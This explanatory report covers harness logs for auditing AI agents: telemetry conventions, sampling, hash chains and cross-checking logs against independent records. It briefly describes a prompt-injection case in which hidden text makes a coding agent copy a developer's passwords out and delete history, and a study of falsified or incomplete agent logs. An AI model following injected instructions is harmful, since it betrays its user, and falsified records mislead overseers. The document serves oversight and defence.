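# Agent harness logs as evidence for AI oversight

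## What an agent harness does and what it records

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools. It might search a customer database, run a command on a computer or request a payment, then read the result and choose its next action. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so other software, called the agent harness, has to write the model's input, carry out the actions it requests, deal with errors and decide when to stop. Nearly everything an agent does passes through its harness, so the harness is the obvious place to keep a record of the work.

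Such records, or logs, have quickly become a research subject. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026. Engineers mostly want logs to find faults. An auditor, meaning a person or body outside a company that checks the company's claims against evidence, wants them because they cover what happened before the end of a run, which is one attempt by an agent at one task. The usual evidence about an agent is its final answer or its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known solutions), and both come from the very end of a run.

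Harnesses vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python with a loop, a single command-line tool and limits on cost and steps. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and a plugin marketplace. Whatever its size, the harness affects the result. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists some of the things it controls, including what information the model receives, which tools it may call, where state is kept, how to recover from failures and when execution may stop. An agent can therefore succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with its model.

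Many papers say "scaffold" where others say "harness". According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before the model runs, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that then executes it. The paper doubts that this distinction holds, since the harness keeps rebuilding those contents during the run, and treating the words as synonyms loses little meaning. An evaluation harness is different. Barbaste and colleagues explain that it wraps an agent, whereas an agent harness wraps a model. It hosts the agent during a test, tracks the run and passes the result to a grader.

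### The agent loop

Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, follows the agent through the small job of adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The harness first assembles a list of inputs: the base instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and the user's request. It sends the list to OpenAI's server, which arranges the items into a prompt and adds its own system message. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to carry out an action. In this example, the tool call is for the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the tool call and its output to the list under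 a shared identifier, and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message for the user and no more tool calls. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that a run can also end when it reaches a step limit, a cost cap or a timeout. A timeout ends an operation or a whole run when its time limit passes. In Codex, the command-line tool has its own time limit, so one command can time out while the run continues. It helps to know which stop condition ended a run, because an agent that ran out of steps can leave the same half-done work as one that stopped because it treated the task as finished.

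Two features of this loop affect what a later reader can learn from the record. First, Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary plus an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt and the user cannot. Even someone with everything the harness received can therefore read only the summary. Second, a model can take in only so much text at once, so when the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the list with a smaller one, and the model works from that version afterward. This is called compaction. To know what the model had in front of it when it made a decision, a reader needs to know when compaction took place and what survived it.

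### Three kinds of record

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system: model inputs and outputs, tool results, and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. It helps auditors to sort these records by what wrote them and what they are about.

The transcript is the readable account of a run. It contains the instructions, the model's messages, any visible reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. Some authors call it a trajectory. It reads more or less like a conversation, and people who talk about reading an agent's logs usually mean the transcript.

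Telemetry is the structured, timestamped data that software emits about its own operation. Harness telemetry covers how long each call took, which calls failed, how many attempts the harness made and which model answered. A harness can do quite a lot that appears in telemetry but not in the transcript.

A second record is an account of the same events in a system that neither the agent nor its harness writes to, such as a payment company's ledger. The harness can cause a ledger entry by requesting a payment, but it cannot write the entry itself or change it afterwards.

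Other papers classify this material differently. *AgentTrace* (2026), which describes a logging framework, sorts events into cognitive, operational and contextual ones, roughly the agent's deliberation, its operations and its dealings with outside services and data. Wang and colleagues sort logging systems by what they store (inputs and results, timing and cost, reasoning, permissions and the state of the agents involved) and by how they capture it. Some systems build the recording into the harness, while others intercept traffic at an outside boundary, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. Recording inside the harness gives an auditor more detail, but a gateway keeps working when the harness's own logging is faulty. If the company that built the agent also runs the gateway, the gateway's log is independent of the agent but not of the company. Wang and colleagues warn that a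 detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence, and this applies to a log whose detail all comes from a single source.

### An invented example: one refund, paid twice

In an invented example, a customer returns a kettle to an online shop and asks the shop's service agent for the $80 back. The agent requests the refund. The payment service pays, but its reply gets lost, and the harness waits until its time limit runs out. The harness then makes a retry, meaning that it repeats the failed operation. The payment service pays again, so the customer has now received $160, and this time the confirmation arrives. A moment later the model's server returns an error, and the harness uses a fallback, meaning that it replaces the failed component, here the model, with another one in the middle of the run. The replacement model finishes the conversation.

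Someone who sees only the final message reads: "Your refund of $80 is complete." Every word of it is true.

Someone who sees only the outcome score, which is computed from the agent's final result, sees a pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example grader for a refund task, which checks that, in the end state, the support ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". Both are true here. The grader also requires a refund call for no more than 100, and the model's only request, for $80, meets that too.

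The log looks like this:

| Time | Event | Where a reader finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The harness sends model A the refund policy, the tool list and the customer's request | Transcript |
| 10:00:04 | Model A requests a refund of $80, and the harness passes the request to the payment service | Transcript, telemetry |
| 10:00:06 | The payment service pays $80; its reply never arrives | Payment ledger |
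| 10:00:34 | The harness reaches its 30-second limit and registers a timeout | Telemetry |
| 10:00:35 | The harness sends the request again; the service pays another $80 and replies "processed" | Telemetry, payment ledger; the reply alone is in the transcript |
| 10:00:37 | Model A's server returns an error, and the harness switches to model B | Telemetry |
| 10:00:41 | Model B tells the customer that the refund is complete | Transcript |

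The right-hand column is the important one. The transcript contains one request and one confirmation, so nothing looks wrong, because the harness made the retry without involving the model. (In a different harness, the timeout would go back to the model as an error message and the model would send a second request, which would also appear in the transcript.) An engineer with the telemetry sees a timeout followed by a second attempt and has reason to suspect a double payment, but can't confirm it, because the first reply would be missing whether that payment failed or went through. The ledger has two $80 entries, which confirm that both payments went through. But the ledger alone doesn't show why the shop paid twice, and a reader who had only the ledger might blame the model, which correctly made only one request.

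A grader that compared the total payments with the price of the kettle would have caught this. But somebody would have had to think of duplicate payments before the test, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that even careful evaluators can foresee everything an agent will do. The harm is plausible, since the behaviours they collect from published log analyses include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

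### Inputs, execution and outputs

If the shop wants to know what to fix, it has to trace the fault to a component. Kirgis and colleagues offer a useful way to divide up a log for this purpose. They picture it as a sandwich, with the agent's step-by-step work between everything it started with and everything it produced, and they mark whether each item comes from the benchmark, the scaffold or the model.

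Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, and they come from several sources. The benchmark supplies the task and its constraints. The scaffold supplies the tools, any planning modules and the stop conditions. The model's provider may add a system prompt. No single party necessarily has all of these inputs, so working out exactly what the agent saw can take some effort. In Codex, for example, the server adds a message to a prompt that the harness assembled.

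Execution is a loop in which the model produces reasoning, plans and requests for tool calls, and the scaffold has the calls carried out. The resulting changes and error messages from the environment feed into the next step. Kirgis and colleagues think the reasoning is especially valuable here because it may reveal an intention before the model acts on it.

Outputs are the final submission and its grading. The model produces the submission, and the evaluation harness runs the grading, using the benchmark's solutions. Graders make mistakes, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, the rubric it used and what it decided.

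In the refund run, the transcript of the execution would not show an investigator what went wrong. The fault is in an input, a scaffold setting that lets the harness repeat a payment request without first checking whether the original went through. There is another fault in the outputs, because the grader never counted the money. The model made no mistakes, so if the shop responded to the complaint by buying a better model, the next lost reply would still cause a double refund.

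The scheme is limited because Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as something done during a benchmark evaluation. An agent that serves real customers has no benchmark. The customer and the company's policy take the place of the task, and usually nobody grades the result. The remaining evidence is the log and any complaint from the customer, who may not complain about receiving an extra $80.

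### Who reads logs, and who doesn't

Kirgis and colleagues observe that most agent benchmarks still report only whether the agent passed or failed. They give two reasons why log analysis has not become standard practice. The first is that doing it well takes time and money, since people have to write and check the labelling rules and a capable model may have to read million-token transcripts several times. The second is that there is little accountability for skipping it. A company can announce a benchmark score without showing anyone the runs behind it, and its readers will mostly accept the number.

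They present this as their belief, not as a survey result. Several of them work for organisations that build log-analysis tools, so one would expect them to favour more log analysis. Still, the explanation is plausible, and the part about effort is easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues, an overlapping group, remark that even researchers who do analyse logs are tempted to rush or skip reading them by hand.

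Although logs are underused, evaluators and the leading laboratories now read them routinely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* that reading transcripts is an important part of how it understands a system, because they can show why an agent failed as well as how often. Its tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. Anthropic says that its staff regularly read transcripts and do not take a score at face value until someone has done so. At OpenAI, a model reviews the tool use and reasoning of the company's internal coding agents after each session and passes suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment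 as one of the company's three ways of measuring alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

Outsiders have less access to logs. Some well-known leaderboards, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs alongside scores, so anyone can check those runs. Outsiders need an invitation to see a company's internal runs, and such invitations are recent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes one. Staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, are due to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026, with permission to review a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs.

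The businesses that deploy agents may be further behind than either group. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of the companies surveyed expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, and 21% said they had a mature model for governing them. Having such a model is only a rough proxy for whether anyone at the company reads the logs.

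## Deciding what the harness must record

An investigator can read only what the harness recorded. Engineers decide what to record when they build the harness, before anyone knows which run will go wrong, and mostly for their own purposes, such as finding slow calls and controlling costs. An auditor needs some of the same data, and some that engineers can usually do without.

### Spans and traces

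Most agent telemetry takes its form from observability engineering, the craft of working out what a running system is doing from the data it emits. The basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation. A span has a name, a start, an end, a status that marks failure, and a set of attributes, which are named values such as the model's name. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of its parent (the operation that started it) and an identifier that it shares with every other span in the run. Software uses these identifiers to join the spans into a tree, which engineers call a trace. The double refund would produce a trace like this one:

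```
invoke_agent refund-agent        10:00:00 – 10:00:41
├── chat model-a                 10:00:00 – 10:00:04
├── execute_tool issue_refund    10:00:04 – 10:00:34   error: timeout
├── execute_tool issue_refund    10:00:35 – 10:00:36
├── chat model-a                 10:00:36 – 10:00:37   error: 500
└── chat model-b                 10:00:37 – 10:00:41
```

(500 is the standard web code for a server error.)

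The tree can include another service's spans only if that service receives the identifiers. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a database vendor's guide, explains that the agent and the MCP server produce two unlinked traces unless both sides pass the identifiers along. If they do, the server's span appears under the agent's call. In the refund run, the payment service's span would then appear under the first attempt and show a completed payment, which the harness had no way of detecting. But the payment company would have to share its spans with the shop.

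### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies common formats and software for telemetry. A common format lets systems exchange spans, but two teams can both emit valid OpenTelemetry data and still mean different things by a model call, as the software vendor TrueFoundry points out. The project therefore also publishes semantic conventions, which standardize the names and meanings of attributes. A working group has been writing the conventions for generative AI since April 2024.

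The trace above uses three of their span types. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the model-call span, which must include the operation and the provider. It should also include the model requested, the model that answered, the reason the model stopped and the token counts. The same document defines the execute-tool span, with the tool's name and an identifier for the tool call. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, also from OpenTelemetry, defines the invoke-agent span, which covers all of the agent's work and can include the agent's name and version. If an operation ends in an error, its span must include an `error.type`, a short code such as "timeout" or "500".

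System instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results are all opt-in under the conventions, so by default a harness records none of this content. A harness can therefore follow the conventions exactly and produce a complete trace of the refund run that contains neither the customer's request nor the $80 figure.

The conventions are also unfinished. Release 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's main conventions moved the generative AI definitions into a separate repository. In *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, the developer Holloran (2026) reports that everything in that repository still had the status "Development" on December 4, 2026, which means that names can change. At least one seems to have changed already. The attribute for tokens written to a provider's cache had "cache_creation" in its name before the move, and Holloran gives it as "cache_write". A search for the old name would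 find nothing in the new data, without reporting an error. An auditor should check which version of the conventions a log follows before counting anything in it.

Software that advertises support for the conventions may not follow them. In the May 2026 talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, graded the libraries that emit this telemetry. Two of them replaced the standard attribute names with their own. Another sent every value as text, so a token count arrived as the string "42". A library near the top of the ranking recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of giving each call its own span. In the refund case, that fault would make the 30-second timeout hard to find, because a tool call without its own span has no separate start, end or status. Groves advises inspecting the raw spans, which is sound advice even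 though Datadog sells a product built to receive this data.

Products from the same company can also differ in how closely they follow the conventions. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta in October of traces that follow them. According to documentation from the monitoring company Honeycomb, Anthropic's Claude Code sets many of the standard attributes but omits agent names and token usage, and it uses its own span names.

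Adding this kind of recording to a new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of the work and engineers review it. A tool called Weaver checks the telemetry against the conventions. It can catch a misspelled attribute, but it can't detect a retry that the harness never recorded.

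### One refund attempt as a span

Under the conventions as they stood before the move, the first refund attempt would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7c1e (the same for all six spans) |
| Span identifier | 03 |
| Parent identifier | 01 (the invoke-agent span) |
| Name | `execute_tool issue_refund` |
| Start and end | 10:00:04, 10:00:34 |
| Status | Error |
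| `error.type` | timeout |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | issue_refund |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call_81 |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Absent unless the shop opted in; otherwise the order number and $80 |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Absent, because no reply arrived |

The second attempt would have a new span identifier and no error. Model A called the refund tool only once, so the harness should copy that call's tool call identifier onto both spans. A reader could then tell that the harness had repeated the call, because two calls from the model would have different identifiers. The conventions only recommend recording this field, and an engineer investigating slow calls might never need it, but here it distinguishes a fault in the harness from a fault in the model.

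The example assumes the harness writes one span per attempt. It could instead write a single span from 10:00:04 to 10:00:36 with a successful status. OpenTelemetry's text on tool spans does not specify which is correct. A reader of the single span would see a slow refund and no sign of a second request.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor who wants to explain a run like this one needs six facts that a trace may or may not contain. The conventions, again as they stood before the move, cover them unevenly:

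| Fact | Field in the conventions | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt number | None | A reader can count attempts only if each has its own span |
| Reason for the retry | None | The failed attempt's `error.type` is a strong hint, if that attempt has a span |
| Model requested and model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | A link between a replacement model and the call that failed |
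| Limit reached | Partly, through `error.type` and the model's stop reason | Step limits and cost caps |
| Who authorised the act | None | Both the person and the rule |
| Harness version | `gen_ai.agent.version` is the nearest | An assurance that the number changes when the harness does |

The gap on retries is partly deliberate. Holloran explains that a model-call span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, because otherwise the recorded time is shorter than the user's actual wait. That rule is sensible for measuring speed, but it means a call that failed twice and then succeeded is recorded as one slow success, without the two failures. OpenTelemetry's separate conventions for web traffic include a counter for resent requests, so a harness that also traces its web requests can recover the number there.

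The two model fields are useful when a provider responds with a different model from the one the harness requested. In Greptime's example, a dated version of "gpt-4o-mini" responds to a request for "gpt-4o-mini". The fields do not reveal the fallback in the refund run, because the harness sent a new request to model B and model B responded, so the two fields match. To see the fallback, a reader has to notice that the previous span failed and was for a different model.

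Limits leave similar indirect signs. A stop reason of "length" means that the model's output reached its maximum size. But when an agent runs out of steps, its last model call can end normally with a tool request, and the trace stops there. Token counts might help show that a run reached a cost cap, but providers count tokens differently. Holloran notes that OpenAI's input token count includes tokens read from a cache, while Anthropic's excludes them. If a call had 10,000 input tokens, 9,000 of them read from a cache, a harness that copied each provider's number unchanged would record 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic.

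Authorisation is the hardest item on the list to record. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks a coding agent to summarise some reported issues. One issue contains hidden instructions to copy the developer's passwords to an outside server and delete the project's history. The agent acts with the developer's own privileges, and the log shows only a series of legitimate-looking tool calls. Recording who authorised each call would not be enough, because the correct entry for every one would be "the developer, by standing permission". The auditor also needs to know which input prompted the act, but a harness can record which texts the model was given and not which of them led it to act. The problem is easier in a shop, where the log can record the policy rule that allowed a refund or the employee who approved it.

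Some harnesses add their own fields to record what the standard attributes leave out. OpenClaw, an open agent platform, adds an outcome, an error category and, optionally, the kind of failure. It also labels each model-call record as covering either a request or a turn, which would clear up much of the confusion over retries. With private fields, though, an auditor has to learn a new vocabulary for every harness.

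### Inspect's evaluation logs

Test software has different defaults, because its users expect to study the runs afterwards and the people in the transcripts are mostly fictional. Inspect, the evaluation harness of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps by default the content that OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it writes a log for each task it evaluates, recording the model, settings, token usage and any error, as well as the input, output, correct answer and score for every test item.

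Inspect is more selective about the raw traffic with the model's provider. The messages in a log are Inspect's own version of the conversation, while the raw request is the exact data sent over the network. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ended in an error. UK AISI considers this enough to verify that the right data is going out, and it takes less storage than keeping every call. One option records the raw data for all calls, and another records it only for errors. Under the default, an auditor who suspects that the 200th request in a run of 300 was malformed will probably not find it in the log unless the provider rejected it.

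The log does keep an identifier and an HTTP status code for each request sent to produce an answer, including retries. An auditor can use these to count the attempts behind a model's answer and to ask the provider about a particular one. Inspect records them for most large providers, except when it sends requests in batches. They cover only calls to the model, so they would not include the payment request in the refund run, which went to a tool.

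Inspect also publishes a small schema for audit entries, which record who changed a score and why. When a reviewer corrects a grade, the entry holds the new value, an optional explanation, the reviewer's name and the reason for the change, such as a bug in the model grader. The original score stays in the history. The same format could record other actions. An entry for the second $80 payment could hold the act, the attempt number, the cause ("no reply within 30 seconds"), the refund rule that permitted it and the version of the harness. These are nearly all the facts that the conventions lack, and they would fit in a few hundred characters. Few researchers seem to be working on the problem. Of the 50 papers on agent security and its foundations that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 11 present attacks, 12 present defences, three are audits and two deal with operations.

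### Which runs to keep, and for how long

A busy service may complete millions of runs, and companies often keep only a sample. The simplest method is to keep a random share *s* of all runs and discard the rest. Suppose that *k* runs contain some rare harmful act. Each of them has a probability of 1 − *s* of ending up in the discarded part, and if the choices are independent, all *k* do so with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of keeping at least one is therefore

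1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If five runs contain a rare act, a 1% random sample has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>) of including at least one of them. A 10% sample raises the chance to 41%, and reaching 95% would require keeping about 45% of all runs. For a 1% sample to have a 95% chance of including an example, the act must have occurred in about 300 runs. Random sampling is fine for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but it is a poor way to find out whether something rare has happened.

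A harness that decides at the start of a run whether to record it has little information to go on. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address as the attributes that should be available for sampling decisions at that point, but none of them shows how the run will turn out.

The alternative, called tail sampling, is to wait until a run ends before deciding whether to keep it. A program called a collector receives the spans, holds them until the run is over and then applies rules to the whole trace. Typical rules keep every run with an error, every unusually slow run and a small random share of the others. Holding all unfinished runs is easy for web requests that take a second but much harder for agents that work for several hours.

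Such a filter looks for technical problems, but an agent can do harm without any. The filter would select the refund run, which contains a timeout and a server error. If the agent instead sent $80 to the wrong customer on the first attempt, every call would succeed, the run would take a few seconds, and the filter would treat it like any other. It would also miss the stolen passwords in the example from Chen and colleagues, because each command did exactly what the agent asked.

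One remedy is to add rules based on consequences, such as keeping every run that moves money, deletes data or sends files outside the company. Tool names are enough to apply such a rule when each tool has a narrow purpose. If a coding agent's only tool is a command line, applying the rule also requires the arguments, which show whether a command is dangerous, and recording those is opt-in. A random share of the remaining runs is still worth keeping because it may catch harms that no rule covers, with the odds given above.

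Logs should be kept for at least as long as the slowest likely discovery of a problem takes. Without a complaint from the customer, the shop might discover the double refund only when an accountant compares refunds with returns at the end of the quarter. If the shop deletes telemetry after 30 days, the two ledger entries will by then be the only evidence left. Some laws also set minimum retention periods.

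### Full content, or something in its place

Ideally for an auditor, the harness would record everything, and cost is a weaker argument against this than it first appears. Engineers reasonably object to the cost. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes a coding agent's telemetry as expensive to store and, worse, impossible to make sense of. But much of the volume is repetition. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so if each step adds one message and the log stores each request in full, *N* steps take up 1 + 2 + … + *N* = *N*(*N* + 1)/2 messages. A 100-step run would store 5,050 messages, of which only 100 are different. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the files better, and UK AISI reports logs about a tenth of their former size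 on typical agent benchmarks, with larger savings on longer tasks.

Privacy is a stronger reason to keep message content out of the logs. Prompts contain customers' names, complaints and account details, and Holloran suspects that a company's monitoring vendor has looser access controls than the company's own database. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a pointer to it on the span. Engineers can then look at timings and errors without reading anyone's messages, and an auditor with permission can follow the pointer to read them.

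This arrangement can fail in several ways. Before the move, OpenTelemetry had not yet standardized how to write the pointers, though its text included a note to do so. If the two stores keep data for different periods, a pointer may remain after the content it points to has been deleted. Sampling can also leave a stored conversation without the span that pointed to it, because OpenTelemetry advises harnesses to upload content whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The software that handles the upload may also alter messages first, for example to remove a card number, and any copy on the span should then contain the altered version. Such redaction is often right, but the log no longer matches what the model read, so readers need a visible mark wherever the two differ.

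A company that wants to hold even less can store a hash, a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. If the shop keeps the hash of a conversation and later hands over the conversation, an auditor can check that the two match. The hash can't be used to recover a deleted conversation. It also does little to hide a short, predictable value. Anyone who suspects that a hash stands for a refund amount can hash every sum from $1 to $500 and compare the results. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this, but the auditor then needs the key to check for a match.

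Hashes work best for long texts that rarely change. OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because of their size, yet an auditor can hardly judge a tool call without knowing how the harness described the tool to the model. The shop could store the full text of each version of its tool definitions and refund policy once, and record the matching hashes with every run. Neither text contains customer data, so the shop can keep both indefinitely.

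## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

An auditor has to consider three possible faults in a log. Someone may have changed or deleted entries after the harness wrote them. In the refund log, for example, a shop employee could delete the timeout. The harness may also have failed to record an event, such as the second payment request. Or it may have recorded something false, such as a reply of "processed" that the payment service never sent. The usual technical protections address only changes and deletions made after the entries were written.

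### Hash chains and checkpoints

A hash chain protects a whole log with hashes, the short codes that change whenever the underlying text does. The harness gives each new entry a code that depends on both the entry and the code before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> || *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, || means joining two texts end to end, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry. With invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer), part of the refund log would look like this:

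| *i* | Entry | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund request for $80 sent | 4be1 |
| 2 | Timeout after 30 seconds | 90c7 |
| 3 | Refund request sent again | d25a |
| 4 | Reply received: "processed" | 17f3 |

If the employee deletes entry 2, anyone who recomputes the codes gets a different value for the repeated request, and no later code matches either. But the employee can also replace the codes from the gap onward with recomputed ones in a fraction of a second, which makes the shortened chain consistent. Its last code might then be 6a0d instead of 17f3, but nobody can tell without knowing the original.

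The chain therefore needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of its latest code held by another party. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that builds hash chains for agents. An outside witness only needs to store the number of records and the latest code from time to time. If the auditor had stored "4 entries, 17f3", the employee's version would fail the check immediately. A checkpoint does not protect later entries, so with hourly checkpoints the employee has up to an hour to rewrite a new entry. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, hopes to fund the work with a hosted witness service, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the need for witnesses, but the reasoning is sound.

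Many logs also carry a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a secret key approved the contents. If the shop holds the key, it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original. A chain doesn't stop anyone from altering the log either. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that authorises agents' actions, chains its records in this way and describes the result as tamper evidence, not tamper resistance.

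Chaining log entries makes it harder to delete old data, which a company may have to do for privacy reasons. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) notes that the company must either keep integrity proofs for the deleted records or accept that nobody can check the records from before a certain date. In a simple chain, keeping the code from the last deleted entry is enough to check all the entries after it.

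### What a valid chain leaves open

If the harness never records the repeated request, the log has three entries with three correct codes, and the chain has no gap. A checkpoint doesn't reveal the omission either, because the witness stores a code for the incomplete log.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made its harness write false records as it ran. The chain verified both in the 14 runs where the harness left out a reply from the model and in the 14 where it added a sentence the model had never produced.

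Harnesses also lose events when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a reply contains more than one, the harness rejects it and prompts the model to send a single call, but the saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, with GPT-5.5 as the model, and found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The incomplete records looked as orderly as the others.

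Careful reading catches only some alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether each record was genuine. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not identify them with both versions side by side, so clumsier edits would be easier to catch, and newer models may do better. A clean omission leaves any reader very little evidence. When aider left out a reply, Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records as unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 faithful ones.

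### Comparing the log with a second record

An auditor needs a second record to find omissions in a log. Financial auditors similarly take confirmations from outside parties and look for the matching entries in a company's books.

Dai and colleagues built such a record into the closed environment where they ran their agents. One part captured everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another captured every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared this record with the harness's log in both directions to find events missing from the log and entries that had been invented or altered. The comparison found every falsehood in aider's 28 falsified runs.

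A harder trial used 84 new runs, with all the matching rules fixed before the first one. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 untouched records. An earlier trial shows why it matters to fix the rules first. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 untouched records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. The researchers then extended those exceptions after seeing the records, which reduced the false alarms to one. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days.

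An entry can be false even when the two records match. In another test, Dai and colleagues had the harness rewrite a failing test result as a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the captured model traffic contained the same false result. The process record exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it included the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. A second record is most useful for checking whether an entry is true when it comes from close to the effect, as the payment ledger does in the refund case.

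Dai and colleagues also retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, because whoever runs the second record could alter it. Each copy matched theirs byte for byte. Few auditors can expect a check this thorough in an ordinary deployment. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

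### An invented example: six extra calls

Suppose the shop's harness logged 1,198 outbound calls in one day, while the network gateway, which should handle all of the shop's outgoing traffic, logged 1,204.

The auditor shouldn't start by explaining six calls, because subtraction can hide larger differences. If only 1,190 entries matched, the gateway would have 14 calls that the harness lacked, the harness would have 8 that the gateway lacked, and the totals would still differ by six. So the auditor matches the entries one by one, using a shared identifier where there is one and otherwise the time, destination and size. Here all 1,198 harness entries have a match, which leaves six gateway entries to explain:

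| Calls | What the auditor finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Each repeats the identifier of a logged call a second earlier | A web library beneath the harness resent them after a dropped connection |
| 1 | The call began just before midnight, and the harness entered it in the previous day's file | The two systems divide the days differently |
| 1 | The harness log has half a line at that second | Two processes wrote to the log at once and damaged an entry |
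| 1 | A backup program on the same machine has a matching entry in its own log | The agent did not make the call |
| 1 | A 48-kilobyte upload to an address found nowhere else in the shop's records | Unexplained |

Anomalies with innocent explanations still need some follow-up. If either resent call was a payment request, the auditor should check the payment ledger. The damaged line is still a gap in the log, even though nobody intended it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured this kind of loss in its own system and found that 9.66% of records disappeared silently with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. At the two-writer rate, the shop would have lost about 116 of its 1,204 entries, so a single damaged line suggests that its processes rarely write at the same time.

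The agent could have made the upload outside its logged path, the harness could have dropped the entry, or a person using the same account could have made the upload. A record of the processes running on the machine might show which happened. Without one, the auditor should report the call as unresolved and name the record that would have resolved it. The harmless explanations for the other five calls are not evidence about the sixth. A call that avoided both the harness and the gateway would not appear in this comparison.

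### Which claims an auditor can check

Companies rarely ask an auditor to verify a log for its own sake. They make claims, such as "a person approves every external email", and the log is supposed to support them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that a claim is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the required records, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
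- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check against a log. For a claim that every action met a specific policy, the verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

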